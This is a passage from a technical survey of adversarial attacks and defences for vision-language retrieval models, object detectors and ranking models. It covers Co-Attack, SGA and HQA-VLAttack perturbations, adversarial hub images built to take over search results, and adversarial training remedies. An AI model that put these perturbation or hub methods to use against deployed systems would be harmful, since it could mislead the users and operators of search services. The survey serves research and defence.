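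The Flickr30k test set has 1,000 photographs with five captions each. A caption search, where the query is a photograph, therefore has five correct answers, and an attack has to make wrong captions rank above all five. An image search, where the query is a caption, has only one correct answer.

### Co-Attack

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, introduced Co-Attack, which changes one image and one caption together because they were concerned that changes chosen separately could cancel out. In one example, altering only the image made ALBEF wrongly judge that it contradicted a sentence it supported. When they also altered the sentence, without regard to the image, ALBEF gave the right answer again.

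In the original paper, Co-Attack chooses a replacement word first and then fits the image to the altered text, because words are discrete and hard to optimise. Later papers describe the order differently. For example, *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that Co-Attack changes both inputs simultaneously.

Let $I$ and $T$ be the original image and text, and $I'$ and $T'$ the altered ones. $E_I$ and $E_T$ are the separate encoders, $E_M$ is the joint encoder, and $D$ measures how far apart two embeddings are (Zhang, Yi and Sang use the Kullback-Leibler divergence). For a model with a joint encoder, such as ALBEF, the attack replaces the word that moves the joint embedding furthest from its original position. It then runs PGD on the image to maximise

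$$D\big(E_M(I',T'),E_M(I,T')\big)+\alpha\,D\big(E_M(I',T'),E_M(I,T)\big)$$

The first term rewards the additional effect of changing the image once the text has changed. The second rewards the combined effect of both changes, which favours image changes that push in the same direction as the text change.

CLIP has no joint encoder. There the attack replaces the word that moves the text embedding furthest, then maximises

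$$D\big(E_I(I'),E_I(I)\big)+\alpha\,D\big(E_I(I'),E_T(T')\big)$$

The image embedding has to move away from its original position and from the altered caption. In both cases $\alpha$ is 3, the image budget is 2/255 and the text budget is one word. Neither objective includes any other item in the gallery.

The baseline in the table also changes both inputs but does not coordinate the changes. The figures are attack success rates for R@1 when the attacker has full access to the model.

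| Model and dataset | Search | Uncoordinated | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, Flickr30k | Captions | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| ALBEF, Flickr30k | Images | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| ALBEF, COCO | Captions | 60.5% | 58.8% |
| ALBEF, COCO | Images | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | Captions | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | Images | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| CLIP, COCO | Captions | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| CLIP, COCO | Images | 29.8% | 32.3% |

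On ALBEF, Co-Attack did not quite outperform all the baselines, although Zhang, Yi and Sang write that it did. Coordinating the image and text attacks made them slightly less successful on COCO caption search and made no difference to image search. An attack that changed only the image, using five scaled copies, reached 70.2% on Flickr30k caption search, almost the same as Co-Attack, which changes both the image and the text.

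The gains on CLIP are more convincing, and they grow as more of the top results are counted. On Flickr30k, the share of caption searches with no correct caption in the first ten results rose from 52.9% to 74.9%. The difference is probably because the attack's objective for CLIP pushes the image away from the caption, which nearly amounts to lowering the similarity CLIP ranks by. The objective for ALBEF only moves the joint embedding away from its original position, and some of the new positions may still produce a high matching score.

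### Shortlist and rerank

ALBEF and TCL shortlist candidates by embedding similarity and rerank them by matching score, so an attacker faces two thresholds.

Suppose a caption search on ALBEF shortlists 100 candidates by similarity, and an attack moves the only correct caption from 1st to 40th place. CLIP ranks by similarity alone, so the same drop there would make the search a miss under both R@1 and R@10. ALBEF's joint encoder rescores the shortlist, however, and may put the caption back in first place. To prevent this, the attacker must either push the caption below 100th place by similarity or make its matching score lower than that of another shortlisted caption.

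Promoting a wrong item is harder for an attacker, because the item must get onto the shortlist and then outrank everything else on it.

The choice of stage made little difference to retrieval in the experiments by Zhang, Yi and Sang. When they changed both inputs without coordination, attacking the separate embeddings succeeded on 66.4% of Flickr30k caption searches and attacking the joint embedding on 65.7%. On visual entailment, which has no shortlist, attacking the joint embedding succeeded more often (52.7%) than attacking the separate embeddings (39.5%). They attribute this to retrieval using the separate embeddings as an intermediate result. The joint encoder also takes those embeddings as its input, so an attack on them can damage both stages. The retrieval success rates measure only the final ranking and do not show at which stage the correct items were lost.

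### Several captions and several image sizes

The Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) of Lu and colleagues attacks all of a photograph's captions instead of one. To study transfer, they took photographs that Co-Attack had altered so that none of the correct captions matched on ALBEF, and tested them on TCL. There, 50.5% of the photographs matched one of the captions that the attack had not used, as in the dog example.

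Other captions are only part of the explanation, though. About 60% of the photographs that no longer matched the attacked caption on ALBEF still matched it on TCL. A large part of the attack therefore did not transfer to TCL.

Even on ALBEF itself, using Co-Attack on one image-caption pair pushed some correct captions much further down the ranking than others. The worst-placed correct caption typically fell to about 2,400th place out of 5,000, while the best-placed one fell only to about 600th.

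SGA has three steps:

1. **Captions:** for each of the photograph's roughly five captions, replace one word so that the caption becomes as dissimilar as possible to the original photograph.
2. **Photograph:** alter the photograph to make it dissimilar to all the altered captions at once. The attack does this at five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original, with a little random noise.
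3. **Caption again:** return to the original caption and choose the replacement word again, this time against the altered photograph.

If $\hat t_i$ is the embedding of altered caption $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\hat v_s$ the embedding of the altered photograph at size $s$, scaled in the same way, then the second step maximises

$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{s}\hat t_i\cdot\hat v_s=-\Big(\sum_i\hat t_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_s\hat v_s\Big)$$

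The right-hand side shows that the attack pushes the photograph away from the sum of its captions, but R@1 depends on whichever of them ranks highest. In the dog example, the similarities of the three correct captions add up to 0.64 after the attack on one caption and 0.67 after the attack on all three. An attacker who minimised the sum would therefore choose the attack on one caption, which fails.

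Although the loss uses only the separate encoders, it succeeded almost every time on ALBEF itself. When Lu and colleagues transferred the altered inputs from ALBEF to TCL, the success rate was 45.4% on caption search, compared with 15.2% for Co-Attack, and 55.3% on image search, compared with 29.5%.

The paper's abstract reports gains of 9.78 to 30.21 points, the

 higher figure being the caption-search result. The lower figure matches a narrower test, in which the attacker altered only the photographs and had to keep the correct one out of the top five image-search results. SGA succeeded 13.50% of the time and Co-Attack 3.72%. On COCO, with both images and text altered, the gains at R@1 were 25.9 points for caption search and 22.3 for image search.

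### What the set contributes

The paper's ablations, again from ALBEF to TCL on Flickr30k, suggest that the extra captions do not produce most of the gain, despite the attack's name and motivation.

| Attack | Caption search | Image search |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 15.2% | 29.5% |
| SGA, five captions, one size | 34.0% | 44.1% |
| SGA, one caption, five sizes | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| SGA, five captions, five sizes | 45.9% | 55.2% |

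Using five captions instead of one added about 6 points on caption search and 4 on image search. Almost all of the caption-search gain came with the second caption. Using five image sizes instead of one added 12 points on caption search and 11 on image search. With one caption, SGA was already 25 points ahead of Co-Attack on caption search.

The competing captions do matter, but dealing with them accounts for perhaps a fifth of the improvement. Rescaling the images accounts for about twice as much, and it is not specific to retrieval, since attacks on classifiers use similar tricks. The rest must come from other differences between the two attacks, such as SGA's more direct loss on similarity. Lu and colleagues did not test a version with one caption and one image size, which would show how much those differences contribute.

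The order of the steps hardly matters. Starting with the image instead of the text gave 45.8% on caption search. Adding a round gave 48.4% but doubled the computation.

Lu and colleagues also combined Co-Attack with momentum, a standard way to make attacks on classifiers transfer better. This raised Co-Attack's success on TCL from 15.2% to 25.4%, a third of SGA's gain, though they describe the improvement from such additions as minimal. Momentum also lowered Co-Attack's success on ALBEF by 12 points.

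All these results assume an attacker who can change both the query and the gallery. SGA's success rate on TCL caption search fell to 21.2% when the attacker could change only the photographs, and to 12.6% when the attacker could change only the captions. A person who uploads a query image to someone else's search engine can change only the photograph.

Attacks transferred to CLIP mostly through the altered captions. Inputs made on ALBEF succeeded on 33.4% of caption searches against CLIP with a transformer image encoder, and the altered captions alone succeeded on 27.2%. On image search, an uncoordinated attack did slightly better than SGA (45.2% against 44.2%). As with grounding phrases, some of the results counted as failures may be reasonable answers to the altered query.

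### Raising the wrong captions

In *HQA-VLAttack*, Liu and colleagues argue that SGA lowers a photograph's similarity to unrelated captions as well as to its own, so its own caption may still rank first. Their attack tries to widen the gap between the two similarities by moving the photograph closer to captions that belong to other photographs.

For an altered photograph with embedding $\hat v$, scaled to length 1, the image step maximises

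$$\sum_{t\in N}\hat t\cdot\hat v\;-\;10\sum_{t\in P}\hat t\cdot\hat v$$

summed over the same five image sizes as in SGA. $P$ contains the photograph's own captions, both original and altered, and $N$ contains the altered captions of the other photographs in a batch of 16. The paper writes the weight on the first set as $\lambda$ and sets it to $-10$, which gives the intended direction only if the attacker maximises the loss.

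Liu and colleagues call this contrastive learning, but it weights every unmatched caption equally, whereas the softmax in CLIP's contrastive loss gives the closest competitors the most weight. The strongest competitor in a gallery of 5,000 captions is also probably not in the batch. Larger batches raised the success rate, which fits the idea that including more competitors helps.

The table shows success on Flickr30k caption searches. DRA is a refinement of SGA from 2024 that uses more varied intermediate images.

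| Surrogate and victim | SGA | DRA | HQA-VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF to TCL | 45.4% | 49.7% | 73.0% |
| TCL to ALBEF | 48.9% | 51.1% | 62.9% |
| ALBEF to CLIP (transformer) | 33.4% | 39.1% | 52.2% |
| CLIP (transformer) to ALBEF | 13.4% | 12.5% | 25.1% |
| CLIP (transformer) to CLIP (convolutional) | 38.8% | 45.5% | 74.1% |

These gains are large, and they hold under the correct measure. Liu and colleagues formally define an attack as successful if it pushes one paired caption out of the first $k$ results, which the useless attack on the dog photograph would do. In their reported success rates, however, they count an attack as successful only if no correct caption appears in those results.

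They used a single random seed and reported no error bars. When Lu and colleagues ran SGA repeatedly, its results varied by less than one point, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 12 to 29 points.

The new loss's contribution is harder to isolate because HQA-VLAttack also changes how replacement words are chosen and which image the attack starts from. SGA takes its replacement words from a language model, which may propose "hate" for "love" since both fit the sentence. HQA-VLAttack prefers words whose vectors are close to the original word's in a collection built to keep synonyms together. It also starts from an image that PGD has already altered so that its features differ from the original's in every layer of the encoder. Removing any of these components lowered the success rate. Running SGA with only the loss changed would be the cleanest test of whether the competitors belong in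 the objective.

### One item for thousands of queries

An attacker who can add an item to the gallery can alter search results without changing any query or correct answer. A spammer, for example, might upload an advertisement to an online shop or social network so that it appears whatever people search for. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) calls such an item an adversarial hub, after natural hubs, which are items that happen to be close to many unrelated queries in a high-dimensional space.

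The attacker collects a sample $Q$ of plausible queries and averages their embeddings $\hat q$, each scaled to length 1:

$$c=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\hat q$$

PGD then alters an image of the attacker's choice to bring its embedding $v$ as close as possible to this centroid, by maximising $\cos(v,c)$. Averaging the queries loses nothing if the goal is high average similarity, because

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos(v,q)=\lVert c\rVert\cos(v,c)$$

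A hub attack uses the same kind of objective as SGA, with the sign reversed. It moves an image's embedding towards the sum of the embeddings of everyone's queries, whereas SGA moves a photograph's embedding away from the sum of its own captions' embeddings.

The formula also implies that a hub's average similarity to the queries cannot exceed the length of the centroid, which was 0.454 for COCO captions in the ImageBind model. Zhang, Suya and colleagues reached 0.392. The average similarity between a caption and its own photograph was only 0.311, so a typical query was closer to the hub than to the correct image.

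They tested this on 5,000 COCO photographs, with 25,000 captions as queries. Each hub started as a random photograph from the gallery and was optimised against 100 of the captions, using 1,000 PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. With ImageBind, one hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 queries on average, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

The embeddings of the correct photographs had not changed, but their R@1 fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. R@10 fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because adding one item can lower any other item by at most one place. Operators who monitored only R@10 would see little sign of an advertisement ranked first in five out of six searches.

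Image-to-image search was more resistant. On a set of bird photographs, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, though it was in the top ten for 87.7%. ImageBind places photographs much closer to each other than to captions, so a hub in an image-to-image search has to rank above photographs that are already close to the query.

Hubs built on surrogate models transferred to two of the four models tested. They ranked first for about 77% of queries on ImageBind and 76% on one version of CLIP, but for 0.2% or less on the other two models. The two vulnerable models have almost identical scores on the clean gallery, so their image encoders may be closely related.

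All these systems rank by embedding similarity alone. If a joint encoder reranked the results, a hub would also need a high matching score for thousands of unrelated captions, which looks much harder to achieve with one image.

### Hubs for one subject, and defences

An attacker can also aim a hub at a single subject by computing the centroid from only the queries about it. In tests by Zhang, Suya and colleagues, hubs for captions containing a given word, such as "cars", ranked first for 28.6% of those captions and 0.2% of all captions. Hubs for groups of captions with similar embeddings ranked first for 100% of their group and 8.6% of all captions.

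The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the word hubs were computed from every caption containing the word. The group hubs seem to have used their groups in the same way. These tests therefore do not measure how well such hubs generalise to new queries, whereas the test with 100 captions out of 25,000 does.

The main defence they tried is query-bank normalisation, which engineers developed against natural hubs. The search service keeps a bank of typical queries and notes which gallery items come up for them. When such an item $g$ is the top result for a new query $q$, the service replaces its similarity with

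$$\frac{\exp\big(\beta S(q,g)\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(\beta S(b,g)\big)}$$

where $b$ runs over the bank queries most similar to $g$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. An item that resembles many typical queries has a large denominator and drops in the ranking.

This cut the rate at which the general hubs ranked first from 85.1% to 0% and restored R@1 for the correct photographs to 49.7%. It did little against the hubs for one subject, since few typical queries resemble them. The word hubs still ranked first for 22.9% of their targets, and the group hubs for 95.3%.

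The defence also takes a lot of computation, because the service has to update its calculations whenever someone adds an item. If it updates them only occasionally, a new hub works until the next update. With a version more than 100 times faster, general hubs ranked first for only 3.3% of queries but still appeared in the top ten for 45.2%.

Compressing, blurring, flipping or similarly altering images before encoding them was a less attractive defence. It cut R@1 on clean data by 14.1% on average, and an attacker who accounted for these changes when creating a hub still made it the top result for 24.6% of queries on ImageBind.

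Zhang, Suya and colleagues did not try adversarial training. They argue that it scales poorly and that researchers have mostly demonstrated its robustness on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. ΔCLIP's adversarial training on web-scale data has since weakened that objection.

They also argue that it is hard to specify which inputs training should teach the model to treat as similar and which as different. A retrieval model must respond to small differences between inputs to tell them apart, and an attacker can exploit the same sensitivity.

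This is a serious problem for text. "A red bus" and "a blue bus" differ by one word, which is the usual text budget, and a model trained to ignore every such replacement could no longer search by colour. The argument is weaker for images, because a person hardly notices a change of 2/255 and still recognises the picture at 16/255. FARE keeps each altered image's embedding near the original one, which requires neither a ranking loss nor a decision about which images and captions belong together. This would also work directly against hubs, because creating a hub requires moving an image's embedding a long way towards the captions. These experiments do not show whether an encoder trained this way would resist hubs without losing too much accuracy on clean searches.

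## Copying the classifier's adversarial training to boxes and rankings

In adversarial training for a classifier, the attack raises a loss and the training step then lowers the same loss. This method can be applied directly to a model with another kind of output by using that model's own training loss, as researchers did for object detectors in 2019 and image search in 2020. The detector became only moderately robust and lost almost half of its normal performance, and the search model failed to train. A detector's loss has two parts that can conflict, while the usual ranking loss has a trivial solution that no attack can disturb.

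### Two losses in one detector

An object detector looks for every object that belongs to a fixed list of classes, such as the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC dataset, and returns a box and a class for each. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, worked mainly with SSD, a detector in which one shared network feeds two branches. One branch predicts classes and the other predicts boxes. The training loss is the sum of a class loss and a location loss:

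$$L=L_{\mathrm{cls}}+L_{\mathrm{loc}}$$

Copying the classifier's method directly means perturbing the image to maximise the sum of the two losses. Zhang and Wang compared the gradients of these losses on the same image and found that they differed in size, so one loss can outweigh the other in the sum. The gradients also had opposite signs for some pixel values, so a change that increases one loss can reduce the other.

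Suppose an image has three pixel values. The gradient of the class loss is (4, 2, −1) and that of the location loss is (5, −1, 3). An attack changes each value by one unit in the direction of the gradient's sign. To a first approximation, the losses change as follows:

| Loss the attack follows | Rise in class loss | Rise in location loss | Rise in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss | 7 | 1 | 8 |
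| Location loss | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Sum | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Adding the losses weakens the attack on each task, since the class loss rises by 5 instead of 7 and the location loss by 7 instead of 9. But for a single small step, following the sign of the summed gradient is still the best way to raise the total loss.

### Keeping the stronger example

Zhang and Wang attack each loss separately and train on whichever altered image has the higher total loss. If $x_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the permitted version of the image with the highest class loss, and $x_{\mathrm{loc}}$ the one with the highest location loss, the training problem becomes

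$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{x'\in\{x_{\mathrm{cls}},\,x_{\mathrm{loc}}\}} L(\theta,x')$$

In the three-pixel example, this rule selects the attack on the location loss, because 10 is more than 8. To save computation, Zhang and Wang take only one gradient step per loss, from a random starting point within the budget of 8/255.

They measured the results in mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box is above 0.5. On PASCAL VOC, SSD scored:

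| Attack used in training | Unaltered images | Class-loss attack | Location-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Class loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Location loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Sum | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Stronger of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

The rule beats the direct translation in every column, by 10.8 points under the class-loss attack and 4.7 under the location-loss attack. Training on just one of the two losses also mostly works better than training on their sum.

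Training on attacks against either loss also protected against attacks on the other. The detector trained only on location attacks resisted class attacks slightly better than the one trained on class attacks, which in turn had a larger advantage against location attacks. Zhang and Wang had already found that an attack on one loss damages both tasks, which they attributed to the shared network.

The results fit the paper's account of conflicting gradients, but the reason for the improvement is less clear than it seems. Both of the rule's candidates lie within the perturbation budget that the direct method searches, so if that search were exact, the rule could never find a higher total loss than the direct method. The rule's advantage must come from the imperfect search or from training on examples that are easier to learn from.

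Some of the gap also comes from the rule-trained detector's higher score on clean images. Under the location-loss attack, it kept a smaller share of its clean score than the sum-trained detector did (66% against 70%), so its lead there comes entirely from the higher clean score. Under the class-loss attack, it kept a larger share (61% against 47%), so the rule did add robustness.

The rule's advantage shrinks further under other researchers' attacks, against which training on the class loss alone protects nearly as well. Against DAG, which works through the class loss, the rule scored 28.5, the sum 26.4 and the class loss alone 28.0. Against RAP, which combines both kinds of loss, the rule scored 44.9, the sum 40.8 and the class loss alone 43.4.

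### Stopping one object from dominating

*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) gives a different reason why the sum works badly. The loss on a single object has no upper limit, so an attack can greatly raise the total by making the detector extremely wrong about one object while it still finds the others. A class with many objects in the image can also dominate the total.

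They therefore clip the class loss and the location loss of every object at a limit $\beta$, set to 6. Once a loss reaches the limit, its gradient is zero and the attack moves on to other objects. Similarly, the hinge loss in Show-and-Fool has zero gradient for a word that already leads by $\kappa$. If the class loss uses natural logarithms, a value of 6 means that the correct class has a probability of about 0.25%, so raising the loss further would hardly change the output.

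Their full method also averages within each class before averaging over the classes. For an image with $C$ classes and $n_c$ matched boxes in class $c$, the attack maximises

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\Big[\min\{\ell_{\mathrm{cls}}^{\,j},\beta\}+\min\{\ell_{\mathrm{loc}}^{\,j},\beta\}\Big]$$

where $\ell^{\,j}$ is the loss on box $j$ of that class. In an image with nine boxes for people and one for a dog, the dog's share of the weight rises from a tenth to a half.

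Chen and colleagues tested these losses on SSD with ten-step attacks at 8/255. They had to write their own version of Zhang and Wang's method because no official code was available. The mAP scores on PASCAL VOC were:

| Attack used in training | Unaltered images | Class-loss attack | Location-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 |
| Stronger of the two | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 |
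| Sum of the two losses, each clipped | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 |
| Sum, clipped for each object | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 |
| Sum, clipped for each object and balanced by class | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 |

The rule again beat the plain sum, this time with almost the same score on unaltered images. Its lead under the class-loss attack was 4.8 points, less than half the lead Zhang and Wang reported.

But when each object's loss is clipped, the sum does as well as the rule under attack, or slightly better, and gains 5 points on unaltered images. This method still follows the summed gradient, even where the class and location gradients conflict. The plain sum may therefore do poorly more because a few objects dominate it than because the two gradients disagree. Applying the rule to clipped losses would help separate these explanations.

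Balancing by class made no real difference on PASCAL VOC, where most images contain few classes. On COCO, whose images are more crowded, it raised the score under the class-loss attack from 10.0 to 14.2 and under the location-loss attack from 14.0 to 15.5. The rule scored 13.0 and 13.4 under the same two attacks.

### A loss for whether anything is there

Some detectors, such as YOLOv4, have a third loss that trains objectness, the predicted probability that a box contains any object. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) attacked the three losses separately and together on KITTI, a set of street scenes on which YOLOv4 scores 80.1 without an attack.

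With ten steps at 8/255, the location attack lowered the detector's score by 10.7 points, the class attack by 9.6 and the objectness attack by 55.8. Attacking the sum of all three losses lowered it by 55.5 points, so adding the other two losses to objectness hardly weakened the attack. With a single step, the summed attack lowered the score by 22.0 points, compared with 27.3 for objectness alone. Extra steps therefore seem to overcome most of the interference between the losses on this detector.

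Choi and Tian suggest that objectness matters so much because class and location predictions both depend on it. In their examples, the attack often made the detector report nonexistent objects.

They then trained detectors on single-step attacks at 4/255 and tested them against ten-step objectness attacks of the same size, on KITTI and on the traffic images in COCO:

| Attack used in training | KITTI | COCO traffic images |
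|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Stronger of class and location | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Sum of all three | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Strongest of all three | 42.3 | 34.8 |
| Objectness only | 49.4 | 33.3 |

Here, Zhang and Wang's rule of keeping the strongest example beats the sum by 2.6 points on KITTI and 0.2 on the traffic images when both methods use all three losses. The sum beats their original rule on both datasets, but that comparison is unfair because the sum includes the loss that the test attacks and the original rule omits it.

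Which losses the attack includes matters more than how it combines them. Training on objectness alone gained almost 10 points over the sum on KITTI but lost 1.3 points on the traffic images. Choi and Tian think the class and location gradients conflict more on KITTI, which would explain why leaving both out helps there. Their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot in which the class and location attacks on a KITTI image form separate clusters. Such plots show which points are close neighbours, but the gaps between clusters are not a reliable measure of distance.

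### Separate filters for clean and attacked images

All of these defences make the detector much less accurate on unaltered images. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, attribute this to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. They took a detector trained with Zhang and Wang's rule, trained it slightly further on either clean or attacked images, and measured its loss on the other kind. The loss rose for most images in both cases.

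Their detector, RobustDet, uses different filters for the two kinds of image. A small network, the discriminator, looks at the image and outputs weights $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M$ that add up to 1. Each convolutional layer then builds its filter as a weighted mixture of $M$ learned filters:

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,\theta_i$$

The detector can thus behave differently on an image that looks attacked. In one version, it must also reconstruct the clean image from the internal features of an attacked one. Choi and Tian describe a similar, earlier detector defence, Det-AdvProp, which uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images.

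On PASCAL VOC, the version of RobustDet with reconstruction scored 74.8 on unaltered images, 45.9 under the class-loss attack and 49.1 under the location-loss attack. Dong and colleagues list 48.0, 29.1 and 31.9 for Zhang and Wang's rule, which they took from the original experiments. Ordinary SSD scored 72.1 on unaltered images in those experiments and 77.5 in Dong and colleagues' own, but this difference of 5.4 points is small next to the 26.8 points separating the two defences on unaltered images. On COCO, the plain version of RobustDet scored 36.7 on unaltered images and 20.6 under the class-loss attack, compared with 42.0 and 0.4 for ordinary SSD.

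This is by far the largest improvement among the detector defences here, and it came from changing the network instead of the attack's loss. Its robustness to an attacker who knows the design is less certain. Such an attacker could look for a perturbation that causes errors in the detector while the discriminator classifies the image as clean. The attacks in the main comparison raise the detection losses but have no separate term for causing that misclassification.

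### What should hold for phrase grounding

None of these four papers tests phrase grounding. Their detectors report every object from a fixed list of classes instead of returning one box for a phrase.

The conflict between class and location should matter less for a grounding model such as TransVG, which has no class loss. Both of its loss terms concern the box, so their gradients probably agree more often. A model that outputs its box as text has only the language-modelling loss. A similar conflict could arise in models like ALBEF, which can learn grounding from the sum of a contrastive and a matching loss. Zhang and Wang's rule of attacking each loss separately and keeping the image with the higher total loss would apply there unchanged.

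Class balancing has no equivalent when there is one phrase and one box. Clipping could still help if a single altered image has to mislead the model about several phrases, because one badly misplaced box could otherwise account for most of the loss.

The objectness results are harder to apply to grounding, because a grounding model normally assumes that the described object is present and so has no objectness probability to attack. The drop in performance on clean images seems the most likely finding to carry over, since the conflict that Dong and colleagues measured does not depend on a list of classes.

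### How a ranking model collapses

RobustDet's discriminator learns from a triplet loss, which is also a standard loss for models that rank images by the distance between their embeddings. Each training example has a query $q$, a positive $p$ that shows the same thing, such as the same product, and a negative $n$ that shows something else. With $d$ for the distance between two embeddings, the loss is

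$$L_{\mathrm{trip}}=\max\{0,\ \beta+d(q,p)-d(q,n)\}$$

It is zero once the negative is further from the query than the positive by at least the margin $\beta$.

Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, tried to train such a model on attacked images, as Mądry and colleagues do with a classifier. The training loss diverged, and they thought this might be because the attacks were too strong. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, described the failure as model collapse, in which the model gives all images the same embedding.

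The formula shows why collapse can be attractive. If every image has the same embedding, both distances are zero and

$$L_{\mathrm{trip}}=\max\{0,\ \beta+0-0\}=\beta$$

An attacker cannot change this, because the altered images have that embedding too. In a model that has not collapsed, the loss exceeds $\beta$ whenever an attack brings the negative closer to the query than the positive is. If the average loss under attack is above $\beta$, the model can lower it by collapsing, which makes it useless for search. With $\beta=0.2$, the average exceeds $\beta$ if attacks raise the loss to 0.8 on a little over a quarter of the triplets, even if the loss on all the others is zero.

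Without attacks, collapse does not have this advantage, because a good model can bring the loss on most triplets to zero. A classifier can similarly give the same output for every image. If it assigns equal probability to ten classes, its loss is 3.3 bits under any attack, but adversarial training can usually reach a lower loss.

This argument explains the collapse described in 2021 but not a loss that keeps growing, because a collapsed model's loss stays equal to the margin.

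### Training against the largest shift

The remedy of 2020 rests on the observation that every attack on a ranking has to move an embedding. Zhou and colleagues therefore search for the perturbation $r$ that moves an image's embedding furthest from where it was:

$$\max_{r}\ d(x+r,\,x)$$

They do this separately for the query, the positive and the negative, and then train with the triplet loss on the three altered images. The search resembles FARE's, except that FARE measures the distance from the output of a frozen copy of the original encoder.

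Training now converged, but the protection was modest on realistic images. On Stanford Online Products, a collection of 120,000 product photographs from eBay, the defence lowered R@1 on unaltered images from 63.1% to 46.4%. An attacker who could change pixel values by 1% of their range could move a randomly chosen product from the middle of an undefended model's ranking to the very top. Against the defended model, the same attacker could move the product to within 7.5% of the top, and one who could change pixel values by 3% could move it to within 0.7%.

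In 2021, Zhou and colleagues pointed out that the largest shift found by this search can be in any direction. It may move the positive towards the query and the negative away from it, which makes the triplet easier. The loss is then zero and the model learns nothing from the example. The shift may also move the images so that the training gradient pulls an embedding towards the wrong group.

### Pulling the positive and negative together

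Their second remedy, the anti-collapse triplet, leaves the query alone and alters the positive and the negative so that their embeddings come as close to each other as possible:

$$\min_{r_p,\,r_n}\ \lVert f(p+r_p)-f(n+r_n)\rVert$$

The training step then lowers the triplet loss on the altered pair, which pushes the two apart again.

The best an attacker can do under this objective is to make the embeddings coincide. Both are then equally far from the query, and the loss is exactly $\beta$. If a gap remains, the triangle inequality limits the loss to $\beta$ plus the gap. The model therefore has almost nothing to gain from collapse, because its loss is little more than $\beta$ even when the attack fully succeeds, and is lower whenever the positive stays closer to the query than the negative.

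To see the difference, suppose the positive is at distance 0.6 from the query and the negative at 1.0, both in the same direction, and an attack can move each by up to 0.5. With a margin of 0.2, the possible results are:

| Search | Distance of positive | Distance of negative | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Highest triplet loss | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Largest shift, in directions that help the model | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
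| Positive and negative together | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Any search, on a collapsed model | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The anti-collapse search is designed to stop before it reaches the worst case, unlike the min-max formula that Mądry and colleagues use for classifiers.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two defences on five datasets. Results for the three with colour photographs are below. The robustness score averages ten measurements under attack, each scaled from 0 to 100. The attack budget was 8/255.

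| Dataset and defence | R@1, unaltered images | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, none | 53.9% | 3.8 |
| Birds, largest shift | 8.5% | 5.3 |
| Birds, anti-collapse triplet | 27.5% | 33.9 |
| Cars, none | 62.5% | 3.6 |
| Cars, largest shift | 30.7% | 7.3 |
| Cars, anti-collapse triplet | 43.4% | 38.6 |
| Products, none | 62.9% | 4.0 |
| Products, largest shift | 46.0% | 31.7 |
| Products, anti-collapse triplet | 47.5% | 50.8 |

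The anti-collapse triplet is better on both measures in every case, but it still greatly reduces retrieval performance on unaltered images. The bird model lost almost half of its R@1 on these images, and attacks removed much of the rest. When the attacker moved a wrong image closer to the query and pushed the right ones away, R@1 was 9.4% on birds and 21.6% on products.

Most of the gain over the older defence comes from leaving the query unaltered, as the anti-collapse triplet does. When Zhou and colleagues made this change to the largest-shift defence, its robustness score rose from 5.3 to 26.6 on birds and from 31.7 to 47.2 on products, which is 74% and 81% of the full improvement. On cars, the share was 60%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.8 lifted the older defence from 36.4 to 63.9, close to the anti-collapse triplet's 67.7. The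 choice of inner maximisation still matters, but less than the headline comparison suggests.

Another variant shows that a model can raise its robustness score by coming close to collapse. It trains on clean triplets and adds a penalty for the largest shift of each embedding. On Fashion-MNIST, an attack could then move an embedding by only 0.022, out of a possible 2. But after an attack meant to bring the query closer to a randomly chosen image, the two embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.964, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.27. Since the attack can hardly have moved the query, the embeddings of unrelated images must already have been about that close. The model had evidently shrunk the whole space along with the shifts. Its R@1 was still 71.2%, and its robustness score was 59.0, partly because the score uses the absolute size of the shift. Dividing the shift by the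 typical distance between unrelated images would correct for this.

### From image search to CLIP

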